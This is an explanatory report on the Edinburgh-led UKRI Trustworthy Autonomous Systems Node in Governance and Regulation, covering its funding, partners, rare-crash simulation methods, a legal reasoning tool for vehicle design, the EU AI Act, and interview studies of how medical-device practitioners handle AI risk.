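# The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation, University of Edinburgh

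## What the Node was and why it was set up

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation (the Node) was a research project at the University of Edinburgh and five other British universities. It studied autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that make decisions and act on them with little or no human intervention, such as self-driving cars, drones and some diagnostic software. The researchers wanted to know how a regulator can approve such a system and who is responsible when it fails. Subramanian Ramamoorthy, a professor of robot learning at Edinburgh, led the project. It ran from November 2020 to April 2024 on about £3.2 million from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national public research funder, through its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). "Node" was UKRI's name for a project within its larger Trustworthy Autonomous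 Systems (TAS) programme.

### Rules that assume a pilot

When the University of Edinburgh announced the project in *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020), it said that the rules for automation still assume a person in charge. Its example was the autopilot, which most planes have and which flies within set limits. Much of the regulation around autopilots relies on a pilot who anticipates trouble and can take over at any moment.

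That assumption saves the manufacturer a lot of work. Before a regulator certifies a system, or formally approves it as meeting set requirements, the manufacturer has to supply assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that the system is acceptably safe. For an autopilot, roughly speaking, the manufacturer must show that the device works under stated conditions and hands over properly to the pilot outside them, and the pilot handles the rest. Without a pilot, the evidence has to cover everything the pilot used to handle, including situations nobody thought to write down.

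Machine learning makes autonomous systems harder to inspect. In conventional safety-critical software, engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, and an inspector can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. A learning-enabled system has at least one part, often its vision, that engineers trained on data. Nobody wrote down a rule for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post, so the inspector has no rule to check. Developers also retrain these parts, so the version on the road may differ from the one a regulator examined.

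The university argued that this strain makes liability and accountability harder to determine. It was also concerned about health and social care, where people may reasonably ask whether an automated decision is fair as well as accurate. Fairness is harder to measure than a braking distance because people disagree about what it means.

In its launch notice, UKRI defined "autonomous system" broadly, to include everything from software algorithms to robots, with varying levels of human control. Joel Fischer of the University of Nottingham went further in a talk in the TAS Governance Node's *Governance Node Seminar* series, where he also included the people around the software and machines. His examples of systems going wrong ranged from fatal accidents to the downgrading of A-level results, the school-leaving grades that an algorithm adjusted in England in 2020. The drawback of such a broad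 definition is that a method of governance that suits one system may be of little use for another. Aviation, for example, has a long-established approval procedure, but a grading formula has nothing much like it.

### The programme around the Node

The TAS programme grew out of EPSRC's Big Ideas initiative, which invited researchers to propose large themes for funding. UKRI put in £33 million from its Strategic Priorities Fund, which supports interdisciplinary research relevant to government priorities. A town hall meeting followed in October 2019 to publicise the money and help academics from different fields find each other, according to UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2021). They needed to do so because UKRI had made mixed teams a condition of funding.

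UKRI divided the programme into a central Hub and several nodes. The Hub came first, in June 2020, when the University of Southampton's *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) named the computer scientist Sarvapali Ramchurn as its leader. Nottingham and King's College London were the other two members. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) put the Hub's share at £11.7 million, including £4 million for "pump-priming", small grants to get new projects started. The Hub had its own research to do, but its particular job was to coordinate the programme and give regulators, companies and ministers one place to go for advice. The nodes were separate entities with their own leaders, but UKRI expected them to collaborate with the Hub and with one another, according to Research Connect's summary of the terms, *UKRI Funding Available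 for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes*.

Each node took one aspect of trustworthiness. UKRI named six:

| Node | Leader | Lead university |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Shane Windsor | Bristol |
| Governance and Regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu | York |
| Security | Neeraj Suri | Lancaster |
| Trust | Helen Hastie | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi | Leicester |

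Edinburgh's announcement, however, counted seven strands. The seventh was responsibility, which UKRI had originally meant to fund as a node too. According to the University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019), the December 2019 call offered up to £20.5 million for seven nodes, at about £3 million each over 42 months. No responsibility node was among the winners. In February 2021 UKRI (2021) opened a separate competition on the subject, offering up to £3 million for as many as four grants, each to start on 1 January 2022 and last 30 months. That total is about what one node would have cost, so UKRI seems to have replaced the missing node with several smaller projects.

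In the new call, UKRI wanted design methods for tracing who is responsible for a system's decisions and failures, and it steered applicants away from general work on responsible innovation. It funded three projects. Lars Kunze at Oxford led RAILS, which the Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project* described as dealing with systems that go on changing after release. The University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* describes the second project, on tracing and allocating responsibility. The philosopher Shannon Vallor led the third, Making Systems Answer, also at Edinburgh, with a grant of just over £559,000. It is easy to confuse with the Node because Vallor worked on both. It addressed the "responsibility gap", which the University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines*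 explained as the problem that arises when a machine acts but cannot bear responsibility for the outcome.

### What the Node promised

On its home page the TAS Governance Node undertook to produce three things.

The Node promised frameworks to connect legal and ethical principles with the way developers build autonomous systems. The two proceed at different speeds. Lawyers interpret general principles such as accountability or privacy case by case, while a team working with machine learning may revise its product every few weeks. A legal review at the end of development comes too late to change much and is soon out of date. The Node therefore proposed designing the governance together with the system, which Heriot-Watt University's *High-integrity software-intensive systems* calls "co-evolving regulation" with development. One obvious objection is that a regulator who has helped to shape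 a design must later judge it. Working early with developers may well be worth that risk, but it makes the independence of the final approval harder to protect.

It also promised tools for regulators, developers and trusted third parties. Ordinary testing checks whether a system does what it should. The Node wanted its tools to also address how systems fail and preserve evidence of failures in a form that someone outside the company could use. Much of this work became research on simulation.

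Finally, the Node promised full-cycle case studies that would follow autonomous systems through a regulatory process from beginning to end, as its partners experienced it. These were meant to inform what the Node called reflexive regulation, in which regulators revise their practice as they learn from cases. The researchers had less control over the case studies than over the other two outputs, because they needed a partner that had a suitable product and was willing to let academics publish what happened, and an approval process that would finish within 42 months.

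*Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, a project page from Horizon, the University of Nottingham's digital economy institute, sets out the effects the Nottingham members hoped for. One was to help shorten the certification of a typical autonomous system, which could be checked, though Horizon gave no figure. Others, such as influencing legal thinking and public perception, would be much harder to measure.

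### The people and the partners

The six universities were Edinburgh, King's College London, Nottingham, Heriot-Watt, Glasgow and Sussex. Their researchers came from computer science and AI, law, AI ethics, the social study of information technology, and design ethnography, which involves observing how people work with a technology to improve its design.

Vallor's part in the Node was a framework to bring together moral, legal, professional, organisational and developer responsibility for a system. The investment firm Baillie Gifford paid for a doctoral studentship attached to this work, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *EFI to fund PhD studentship for £3.2m project on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. Two legal scholars, Burkhard Schafer and Lachlan Urquhart, led on law and society. According to Edinburgh Law School's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Governance and Regulation*,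 Schafer studied how to build legal norms and human values into machines and surveyed existing forms of governance, while Urquhart worked towards a "trustworthy by design toolkit" for developers.

The University of Edinburgh's record of the grant lists five more co-investigators: Vaishak Belle, Alan Bundy, P. Jackson, Alex Lascarides and Ajitha Rajan. Andrew Ireland was a co-investigator at Heriot-Watt. A later policy response from the UKRI TAS Hub adds Robin Williams, who directed Edinburgh's institute for the study of science and technology; Stuart Anderson, a dependability specialist; and Phoebe Li, a reader in law at Sussex.

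Twenty outside organisations joined as partners, including several from aerospace and defence. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British aviation, took part through its Innovation Hub. Other partners included NASA's Ames Research Center in California, the manufacturers BAE Systems and Thales, and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Dstl. Several smaller firms specialised in assurance. According to the TAS Governance Node's *Partners* page, Adelard was a safety consultancy dating from 1987, D-RisQ sold automated tools for verifying software, and Imandra began by checking financial algorithms for glitches and unfair behaviour.

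The CAA was the only regulator on the founding list of twenty, so the Node began with a direct link to a regulator only in aviation, where formal certification was already most mature. The Node had also announced trials in health and social care. From that field, the list included Optos, a maker of retinal imaging equipment, and Scotland's Digital Health & Care Innovation Centre, but not the agency that regulates medical devices in Britain.

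### Ramamoorthy as leader

Ramamoorthy came to governance from engineering. He received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2007, with a thesis on robot motion planning and control, and joined Edinburgh the same year. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Prof. Subramanian Ramamoorthy* lists his field as robot learning and decision-making under uncertainty, or how a machine should act when it is unsure what is around it or what people will do next.

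From September 2017 to the end of 2020 he was also a vice president at Five AI, a British start-up building self-driving cars, where he was responsible for prediction and planning. His University of Edinburgh profile says that ideas from this research went into the StreetWise trials on public roads in London and into a platform for developing vehicles and assuring their safety. The post overlapped with the Node by two months. He then stayed on as a scientific adviser until 2023, according to GAIL, the Edinburgh laboratory for generative AI that he later directed, and Bosch bought the company during that time. He therefore knew at first hand what it takes to make a safety case for a learning-enabled vehicle, and for most of the Node's existence he was also advising a firm in an industry whose regulation the Node studied.

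The documents show that Ramamoorthy did more than run the grant. He is an engineer, and he co-supervised the doctoral studentship with Vallor, a philosopher. He is named on the Hub's policy response, and in June 2022 he and Vallor briefed a seminar on AI and accountability at the Scottish Parliament. The University of Edinburgh's *Ram Ramamoorthy speaks at Scottish Parliament briefing panel* reports that he covered how Scotland was using AI and Vallor covered the ethics.

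### The seminar series

The Node's most regular contact with the rest of the programme was a series of talks, many of them online. Its list of *Previous Seminars and events* has 23 entries. A second list, *Previous Seminars*, adds a talk by Lorenzo Strigini of City, University of London, on why probabilistic predictions about a driverless vehicle's safety are so hard to trust.

Fischer spoke for the Hub, and three of the five sister nodes sent speakers. Hastie presented the Node in Trust. According to the TAS Governance Node's summary of her talk, her team was building computational models of how far a person trusts a machine, adapting them to cope with errors, and testing them on users. John Downer outlined the Functionality node's work. Luke Moffat, Joe Deville and Catherine Easton, from the Security node, described a collaboration with National Highways, which runs England's main roads.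 They had used creative and arts-based methods to get staff talking about public engagement, contractors and customer protection. The TAS Governance Node described the results as initial insights that might be relevant to governance.

Speakers from the Node's own partners gave five talks. Jane Fenn of BAE Systems traced the evolution of aerospace standards, Colin O'Halloran of D-RisQ went through the verification objectives for safety-critical aircraft software, and Peter Davies of Thales discussed where simulators fit and where they do not. Robin Bloomfield of Adelard spoke on what machine learning means for assurance and regulation, and Andre Burgess of the National Physical Laboratory on a framework for assuring autonomous ships. Speakers from outside the partnership included Mykel Kochenderfer, Anthony Corso and Sydney Katz of Stanford, on automated decisions and their verification, and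 the sociologist Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who asked how anyone can know that a self-driving car is safe. Nobody from the CAA appears on either list, so the series gave the Node's researchers more practice in talking to people who have to satisfy regulators than in talking to regulators themselves.

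## Computational tools for specifying and testing safe behaviour

Testing whether a self-driving car behaves safely first requires a definition of safe behaviour. In September 2021, researchers from across the TAS programme held a workshop on that problem. Their paper, *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022), lists Ramamoorthy and the leaders of the Verifiability and Functionality nodes as co-authors, and acknowledges the Node's grant and six others.

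### Writing down what a machine must do

Engineers can show that a system deserves trust by proving that its software has some property, monitoring the system while it runs, or testing it. Abeywickrama and colleagues pointed out that all three methods need a specification to compare the system with.

Driving rules make poor specifications for software. The Highway Code, Britain's rulebook for road users, tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. Learners find out from an instructor how much room to leave, but software needs a distance, which the rule doesn't give. The Code also tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. Whether a car obeys this rule depends partly on what the other driver does, so engineers have to assume something about that driver, and a poor assumption weakens their safety argument.

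A precise rule can also be a bad one. The paper's example is a car trying to cross a market square full of people who pay no attention to traffic. The safest thing is to wait until the way is completely clear, but that might take hours, so a car that scored perfectly on safety would be useless. A human driver would creep forward.

The paper lists ten open problems. The one for governance and regulation is how to find out which facts about a machine's surroundings will hold and what a requirement is meant to achieve. Software engineers usually write specifications on the assumption that certain facts hold whatever the machine does, but nobody fully knows those facts on a street or in a hospital. The purpose of a requirement can be just as hard to identify. For software that reads medical scans, the only available requirement may be that it agrees with what an expert would say, and no system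 can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

For vehicles, the authors wanted shared libraries of test scenarios, more use of simulation and independent audits. They cited a 2019 report co-written by Ramamoorthy and published by Five AI, his employer at the time. They called for new software tools to measure errors and search for failures. But they thought most failures begin with the people and organisations around a machine, and that regulators should therefore map responsibilities before anyone designs the tools. That is plausible, though they gave no figures to support it.

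### Estimating the chance of a rare crash

Craig Innes, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, worked with Ramamoorthy on cases where the rule is clear but failures are rare. In an earlier paper, *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (2021), they built a statistical model of how well a robot meets its specification in different conditions and used it to pick the most informative experiments to run next. In their next paper, which the Node's grant funded, they turned to the harder problem of estimating the probability of a crash.

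*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives an example of why rare failures are difficult to find through simulation. A car's obstacle detector is 99% accurate and processes 20 images a second, and the car crashes only if the detector misses an obstacle for a whole second. The chance of 20 misses in a row is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, so a tester using ordinary simulations would expect to need 10⁴⁰ of them to see one crash.

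Their method starts with a safety rule in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. STL adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, each with a time window. The rule for their experiment was:

always, from time 0 to time T: distance between the two cars ≥ 2 metres

They counted any run that broke this rule as a crash. (They measured from the camera behind the windscreen, so the actual gap between the cars was smaller.)

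STL also gives each run a robustness score, which measures by how much the run satisfied or broke the rule. In the standard version, the score for this rule is the smallest distance between the cars during the run, in metres, minus 2. A run in which the cars came within 3.5 metres scores 1.5, and one in which they came within 1.2 metres scores −0.8. Testers can use the score to rank runs in which nothing went wrong, then look for crashes in runs similar to the close calls.

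Another problem is that simulated street scenes do not look much like real ones, so a detector's mistakes on them are a poor guide to its mistakes on a road. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore left out the images and used a perception error model, which takes a few facts about an obstacle and predicts how likely the real detector is to see it. To build one, they ran YOLO, a widely used detector, on KITTI, a collection of real traffic images. They then trained a small neural network on 37,498 obstacles to predict hits and misses from the type of vehicle, its position and angle, and how much of it was hidden. At each step, the simulator randomly marks the obstacle as seen or missed, using the probability the network gives.

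That still leaves the crashes too rare to observe. Importance sampling deals with this by making failures common on purpose and then correcting for it:

estimated probability = (1/N) × the sum, over the runs that crash, of p(run) / q(run)

N is the number of runs, p is the probability of a run with the normal detector, and q is its probability with the rigged one. If the detector in the earlier example of 20 misses is rigged to miss 90% of the time, about 12 runs in 100 crash, because 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. Each crash gets a weight of (0.01/0.9)²⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Multiplying this weight by 0.12 gives a crash probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰ from a hundred runs.

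Rigging the detector by the same amount throughout works in this toy case, where every miss matters. In a longer drive, most misses do no harm because the other car is still far away. Each miss also makes the run less realistic, so a good sampler should produce misses only when they matter. Innes and Ramamoorthy trained another small network to do this, with the distance between the cars as its only input. They ran 100 simulations, sorted them by robustness score, and adjusted the network to make runs like the worst few per cent more likely. After ten rounds, they ran a final 100 simulations to get the estimate.

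They tried it on emergency braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two cars travel at 70 km/h, 15 metres apart, and the one in front brakes. The car behind brakes hard if its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. Each run lasts five simulated seconds.

Ten thousand ordinary runs produced no crashes. With a detector set to miss half the time regardless of distance, 77 runs in 100 crashed, but those crashes were so unlikely that the estimated crash probability was 2.64 × 10⁻⁴⁸. With the trained sampler, 52 runs in 100 crashed, and the estimate was 5.02 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 200 trillion. The standard error over ten repetitions was 3.83 × 10⁻¹⁵. Each estimate took about 1,200 simulations, including the training runs.

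They also checked whether the choice of robustness score matters. The standard score selects the run with the single closest approach. An alternative based on averages selected a run in which the cars stayed close for longer but never came quite as close. A smoothed score fell in between. The sampler behaved differently under each score in the early rounds, but the final estimates were similar, ranging from 2.01 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 6.76 × 10⁻¹⁵. The choice might have mattered more with fewer rounds, so a regulator who accepted such evidence would want to know which score the manufacturer had used.

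### What a regulator could conclude

The standard error is large, at about three-quarters of the estimate, but this hardly matters for regulation. A regulator who would approve a car at a risk of five in a quadrillion would also approve it at fifteen in a quadrillion.

The standard error only measures how much the method's estimates vary when it is repeated, so a small one does not show that an estimate is accurate. The crudely rigged detector had a standard error less than a fifth of its estimate, but that estimate was 33 orders of magnitude below the trained sampler's. Innes and Ramamoorthy had no independent true value to check either estimate against, because getting one would take far too many ordinary runs. They had to judge by how many runs crashed and how probable those crashes were under the perception error model.

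The method's results therefore depend on that model. Given one obstacle that the detector saw and one that it missed, the model rated the first as easier to see about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That score is modest for a model whose outputs the method multiplies together dozens of times. If the real detector misses 2% of images rather than 1%, 20 misses in a row become about a million times more likely.

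The image labels also omit weather, time of day and reflections from the road, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. I expect this to matter more than any of the other limitations, because such conditions persist. Glare that hides a car in one image will probably hide it in the next, but the simulator draws each image separately. If, for illustration, low sun blinded the detector for the crucial second in one drive out of a million, the chance of a crash would be around 200 million times the published estimate.

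The model also cannot produce false detections, because its training data included only obstacles that were really there. The test would therefore miss cases where a car brakes hard for nothing and could be hit from behind.

A regulator therefore could not treat one in 200 trillion as the car's crash risk, even for this manoeuvre. The method is more useful for finding how a system fails, or for comparing two versions of the same software under the same assumptions. Even then, the manufacturer should have to show that the perception error model matches the detector on new images, including some taken in bad weather.

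### Rare traffic violations

Innes and Ramamoorthy later tested their sampler on problems with a known answer, and it performed poorly. They reported the results and proposed a replacement in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), which the Node also funded.

The new method, adaptive multilevel splitting, leaves the detector unaltered. It starts with 250 ordinary simulations and scores each one against an STL rule. It discards the 25 safest and replaces each with a copy of a riskier run, cut off at the moment that run first became riskier than the discarded ones. The simulator then continues each copy with new random errors. Repeating this moves the whole group towards failure. Each round keeps nine-tenths of the runs, so the estimated probability of failure is 0.9 to the power of the number of rounds, multiplied by the share of the final runs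 that break the rule. Reaching a probability of one in a thousand takes about 66 rounds. To save time, the program stores each run's score at every step instead of recomputing it for the copied part.

The test was a four-second lane change on a motorway, with a stationary obstacle ahead and two other vehicles getting in the way. This time the modelled detector used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the error model included mistakes about an obstacle's position. The four rules came from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, and other researchers had already translated them into STL. The reference values came from 100,000 ordinary simulations.

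| Rule | Reference value | Splitting | Earlier sampler | 250 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.0088 | 0.0000071 | 0.012 |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 0 |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.0036 | 0.0047 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 0.000048 | 0.00035 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting gave estimates reasonably close to the reference values for three rules. For the rarest violation, its estimate was about seven times too high, although the reference value is also rough because it is based on only about five violations. The estimates also varied a lot between repetitions. For unnecessary braking, the reported spread of 0.0021 was larger than the estimate.

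The comparison with 250 ordinary runs somewhat favours the new method, because splitting keeps restarting simulations. By my arithmetic, it needed roughly 1,500 partial runs on top of the first 250 for the unnecessary braking rule. The same number of full ordinary runs would have produced three or four violations. The paper acknowledges that its comparison does not settle which method is more efficient, and plans to repeat it with equal computing effort. Splitting should have a clearer advantage when failures are much rarer than these, but then there is no reference value to confirm this.

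The column for the earlier sampler matters most to a regulator. For unnecessary braking, its estimate of the failure probability was too low by 18 orders of magnitude. On the rule about holding up traffic, Innes and Ramamoorthy saw that more of the runs failed as training went on, while the estimated probability of failure fell. The sampler had settled on a few improbable ways to fail and was missing the common ones. This does not prove that the 2022 braking estimate was wrong, since that task was simpler and the sampler had only one input to learn from. But there was no reference value to check that estimate against, and the method is known to underestimate risk.

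Splitting approaches the right answer as the number of runs grows, but nothing guarantees how close it is after 250. It was also sensitive to how many runs were discarded per round. On the rarest rule, discarding too few or too many often left every run with the same score, which stops the method from continuing. The tests covered only one scenario, with fixed starting positions and other vehicles that did not react to the car.

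### When the rules conflict

All of this depends on somebody having already decided which rules apply to the car. To help with that earlier step, the Node's legal researchers worked with colleagues in computer science and logic to design LeSAC, a program that helps engineers see the legal consequences of a design. Lu, Yu and four colleagues, including Schafer, Urquhart and Ireland, described it in *An Argumentation and Ontology Based Legal Support System for AI Vehicle Design* (2022), with funding from the Node. They gave the details in a companion paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). Design Informatics lists both papers among the Node's outputs on its project page, *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation*.

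Their example of the problem is the rule that a driver must not be drunk. If the car is the driver, it always complies, because a car cannot be drunk. The rule may instead still apply to a person inside, who must stay sober without the manufacturer having to ensure it. Or the car might have to check that at least one passenger is sober. An engineer needs to know which reading applies, since only the last requires a breath sensor or something similar.

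LeSAC begins with an ontology, a formal list of legal concepts and the relations between them. The usual ontology languages do not support sensible reasoning once an ontology contains a contradiction, and the law contains many contradictions. LeSAC therefore also uses formal argumentation. It treats each chain from facts through rules to a conclusion as an argument, and looks for arguments that contradict each other. Each legal rule is tied to a principle, and a ranking of the principles determines which argument wins.

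In one test case for LeSAC, a driverless car hits someone, and its only passenger is drunk. One rule requires whoever caused the accident to move the injured person to safety, which means getting out. Another forbids letting a drunk passenger leave the car alone. If the design treats the passenger as the driver, LeSAC reports a conflict. The duty to help rests on the principle of protecting human life, and the duty to keep the passenger inside rests on the principle that AI products should not expose their users to extra risk. The passenger gets out if protecting life ranks first, and stays inside if the order is reversed. In both cases, LeSAC lists the facts, rules and ranking behind its answer, which an auditor could check.

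LeSAC's weak point is that somebody has to supply the ranking from which it draws its conclusions, and in a hard case the lawyers would be arguing about that ranking. The paper's statement that a design without conflicts complies fully with the given laws is also somewhat risky, because the design complies only with the rules that somebody has typed in. In the example, these were simplified versions of a few traffic and criminal laws, and the paper does not report a trial with working engineers. I think LeSAC is more convincing as a way of documenting a legal decision than as a way of making one. The Node's papers did not connect it to the simulations, although an engineer could in principle settle the rule with LeSAC and then test the car against it in STL.

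Members of the team have continued this work. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) extends the system's explanations of why a design choice is legally justified. *A Legal System to Modify Autonomous Vehicle Designs in Transnational Contexts*, by Lu, Yu and colleagues, addresses cars that must satisfy changing laws in more than one country. *A quantitative legal support system for transnational autonomous vehicle design* (2025) describes a related system that uses numerical scores to resolve conflicts between British, French and Japanese traffic rules, such as which side to drive on and whether a car may carry a speed-camera detector. These cases are easier than that of the drunk passenger because the law in each country is fairly clear.

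### Testing since the Node's papers

The review *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) lists several standards that companies can now follow: ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for safe design, ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity, and UL 4600 for driverless vehicles. ISO 21448 is the closest to the Node's work because it covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a working detector failing to see a car in low sun. The review found that standards for simulation and testing were still developing and that methods of measuring performance remained fragmented, so a regulator may have no good way to compare simulation results from two manufacturers.

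There has been some progress towards the shared resources that Abeywickrama and colleagues wanted. Connected Automated Driving, a European website on automated transport, describes a community platform called SAVVY for simulation, test scenarios and safety assurance. The website also reports that several companies have been testing driverless vehicles in London and plan to carry passengers.

According to the 2026 review, autonomous vehicles increasingly use vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, and researchers have begun to build trustworthiness benchmarks for them. The Node's perception error models imitated detectors that could miss an obstacle or place it slightly wrong. A vision-language model can detect every obstacle and still misread a police officer's signal, so an error model for it would have to reproduce that kind of mistake too.

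## Legal analysis, field studies and sector case studies

The Node's simulations and legal support system need someone to supply their requirements. Lachlan Urquhart, the Edinburgh lawyer who was planning a toolkit for developers, looked for those requirements in European law. He also worked with Andy Crabtree and Glenn McGarry, computer scientists at Nottingham, to find out how practitioners deal with risk day to day.

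### What the draft AI Act asked of designers

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) reviews the draft for researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and designs systems around those users. In the paper, a provocation is, roughly, a legal duty that opens up new work for designers.

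The draft banned a few uses of AI and kept its detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system could fall into that class because it was part of a product that already needed an independent safety check, such as a medical device. It could also do so by serving a listed purpose, such as hiring or border control. Urquhart and colleagues presented the resulting duties as openings for HCI research. Put as questions for a design team, they come to something like this:

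| Duty in the 2021 draft | Question for designers | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Use representative, error-free data and check it for bias | How can people keep control over the data that trains the system? | Kept, but free of errors only as far as possible |
| Test for intended use and foreseeable misuse | What might users or attackers do that the developer never intended? | Kept |
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | What goes wrong once the system enters a real workplace? | Kept |
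| Keep logs and technical documentation | Can the system's own architecture help to show that it complies? | Kept, with simpler paperwork for small firms |
| Let people oversee the system | What does an operator need in order to step in? | Kept |

The paper is most useful on oversight. Research on explainable AI grew partly out of a belief that the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Lawyers were still arguing about whether it did. Urquhart and colleagues warned developers not to misread the AI Act in the same way. The draft Act required people to be able to interpret a system's output so that an operator could notice a problem, override the result or press a stop button. A program that highlights the suspicious part of a scan provides a kind of explanation, but this does little for oversight if the radiologist has no time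 to look again and no means of rejecting the result.

The paper also cast doubt on whether meeting all these duties would make a system trustworthy. A provider could meet every duty and still build one that violated people's fundamental rights, and the draft gave no rights to the people affected.

The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, partly addressed that criticism. It lets people complain to a regulator and requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. It also gives people a right to an explanation of many decisions made using high-risk systems, so explanations no longer serve only to support oversight.

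The Act as adopted applied the high-risk duties to listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. On either timetable, the duties do not yet bind makers of AI medical devices in late 2026. They bind providers of hiring tools unless the postponement became law before 2 August 2026.

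Urquhart and colleagues listed cars and aircraft among the products within the Act's reach, but the Act leaves both to their own sector laws, which the EU is supposed to align with it later. The duties in the table therefore do not apply directly to self-driving cars, the Node's most common example. British firms have to comply with the Act only if they sell in the EU or people there use their systems' output.

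### How practitioners recognise risk

*AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024) examines how people recognise risk at work, whereas laws and checklists describe it in general terms. The sociologist Michael Lynch coined the word "epistopic" for a basic topic of knowledge, such as measurement or proof, that researchers study by looking at what people do. Measuring in a sawmill, for instance, is a different activity from measuring in a laboratory. An epistopic of risk is a kind of risk as people know it from handling it in their jobs. It is "iterable" because other researchers can look for it in other workplaces and add to the account.

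The study had five participants. Three worked for a medium-sized international maker of medical devices, as principal data scientist, project manager and director of research. The fourth was a cyber-security expert who assessed machine learning in vehicles for a very large electronics company. The fifth was a policy expert who had worked for the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), a British regulator that was not on the Node's founding list of partners. The researchers held five video calls of about an hour each, without set questions.

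Some of the risks arose because engineers did not know that a component used machine learning, which limits how much a risk assessment can help them. The security expert described a braking system with 18 to 23 sensors, all using machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign it off told interviewers that there was no machine learning on their vehicle.

Other risks depended on how customers used a product. The research director compared disease screening in Scotland, where one small service controls which images go to people and which to software, with screening in England, where images pass up through a chain of increasingly expensive staff. The software was used at two points in the English chain and had a different error rate at each. The manufacturer had also built a program that could answer "I don't know". It classified nine images in ten and left the tenth to the customer,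 which kept mistakes very low. Some customers disliked the extra work, but making the program decide more cases would have meant getting about one in a hundred wrong.

The participants had practical ways of handling many of these problems. If a device has no predecessor to compare it with, the manufacturer brings in well-known experts to agree on a minimum accuracy, then has to persuade the regulator that it chose the right experts. The manufacturer also freezes a model's learning before release, so that the version in the clinic is the one the regulator assessed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved another company's image-reading software only for the camera model on which the company had tested it. The security expert preferred to attack systems deliberately, by corrupting their training data or changing their surroundings, and found it quite easy to push them outside their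 accepted margins of error.

Nobody had an answer for very large-scale failures. The expert's example was a car that stops because it can't tell what state its brakes are in. Stopping is sensible for one car, but an attacker might make 40 million cars stop within an hour. The expert said an engineer who signs off such a system should have an explanation ready for a court, but admitted, "I honestly don't know how to do that at the moment." The Node's crash simulations don't address this problem because they involve only a few vehicles and no common cause that could stop millions at once.

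The research director says in the paper that changing a device's purpose can mean a clinical trial and a new filing, which the text prints as "£510K" and discusses as a large sum of money. The director almost certainly meant a 510(k), the FDA's procedure for clearing a device by comparing it with one already on the market. This doesn't affect the director's point that the delay could reach a year and a half.

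Crabtree and colleagues defended their sample of five people by citing influential design research based on less, including a paper that used two minutes of data from two people. Their better argument was that the risks come from how organisations arrange the work, so someone else in the same job would face them too. A single clear case shows that a risk exists, but not how common it is or whether it matters more than others. Three of the five people were also colleagues speaking on the same calls. The manufacturer had to approve the researchers' reports of its calls, and a non-disclosure agreement keeps the transcripts private.

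The paper goes too far in claiming that, as far as its writers know, existing frameworks contain none of these risks. It cites the AI Act's rule on foreseeable misuse itself, and guidance from American, Canadian and British regulators on models that get worse after release. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that frameworks mention such risks in general terms, but that a manufacturer won't learn from them that the English screening system will change its program's error rate.

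### Who answers for a medical decision

McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility and Regulation*, used four one-hour interviews with the same mix of people from a regulator and a device manufacturer. Several quotations match those in the epistopics paper word for word, so this appears to be a second analysis of the same interviews, and its agreement with the first adds little independent support.

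The paper's main finding is that accuracy alone cannot settle whether a medical AI deserves trust. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. At one setting, the program misses 5 of the sick and wrongly refers 990 of the healthy. At another, it misses 10 and wrongly refers 495, which is about half as many mistakes overall. The manufacturer's data scientist pointed out that a setting like the second might also be better for a slow disease, because a patient who comes back every year will probably get a correct diagnosis later, while each false alarm costs money and causes worry. For a fast-growing cancer, most people would choose the first. The "social measures" in the paper's subtitle are where the program sits in the workflow, how much automation the customer wants and what happens after a mistake. The paper does not turn them into a scale or score.

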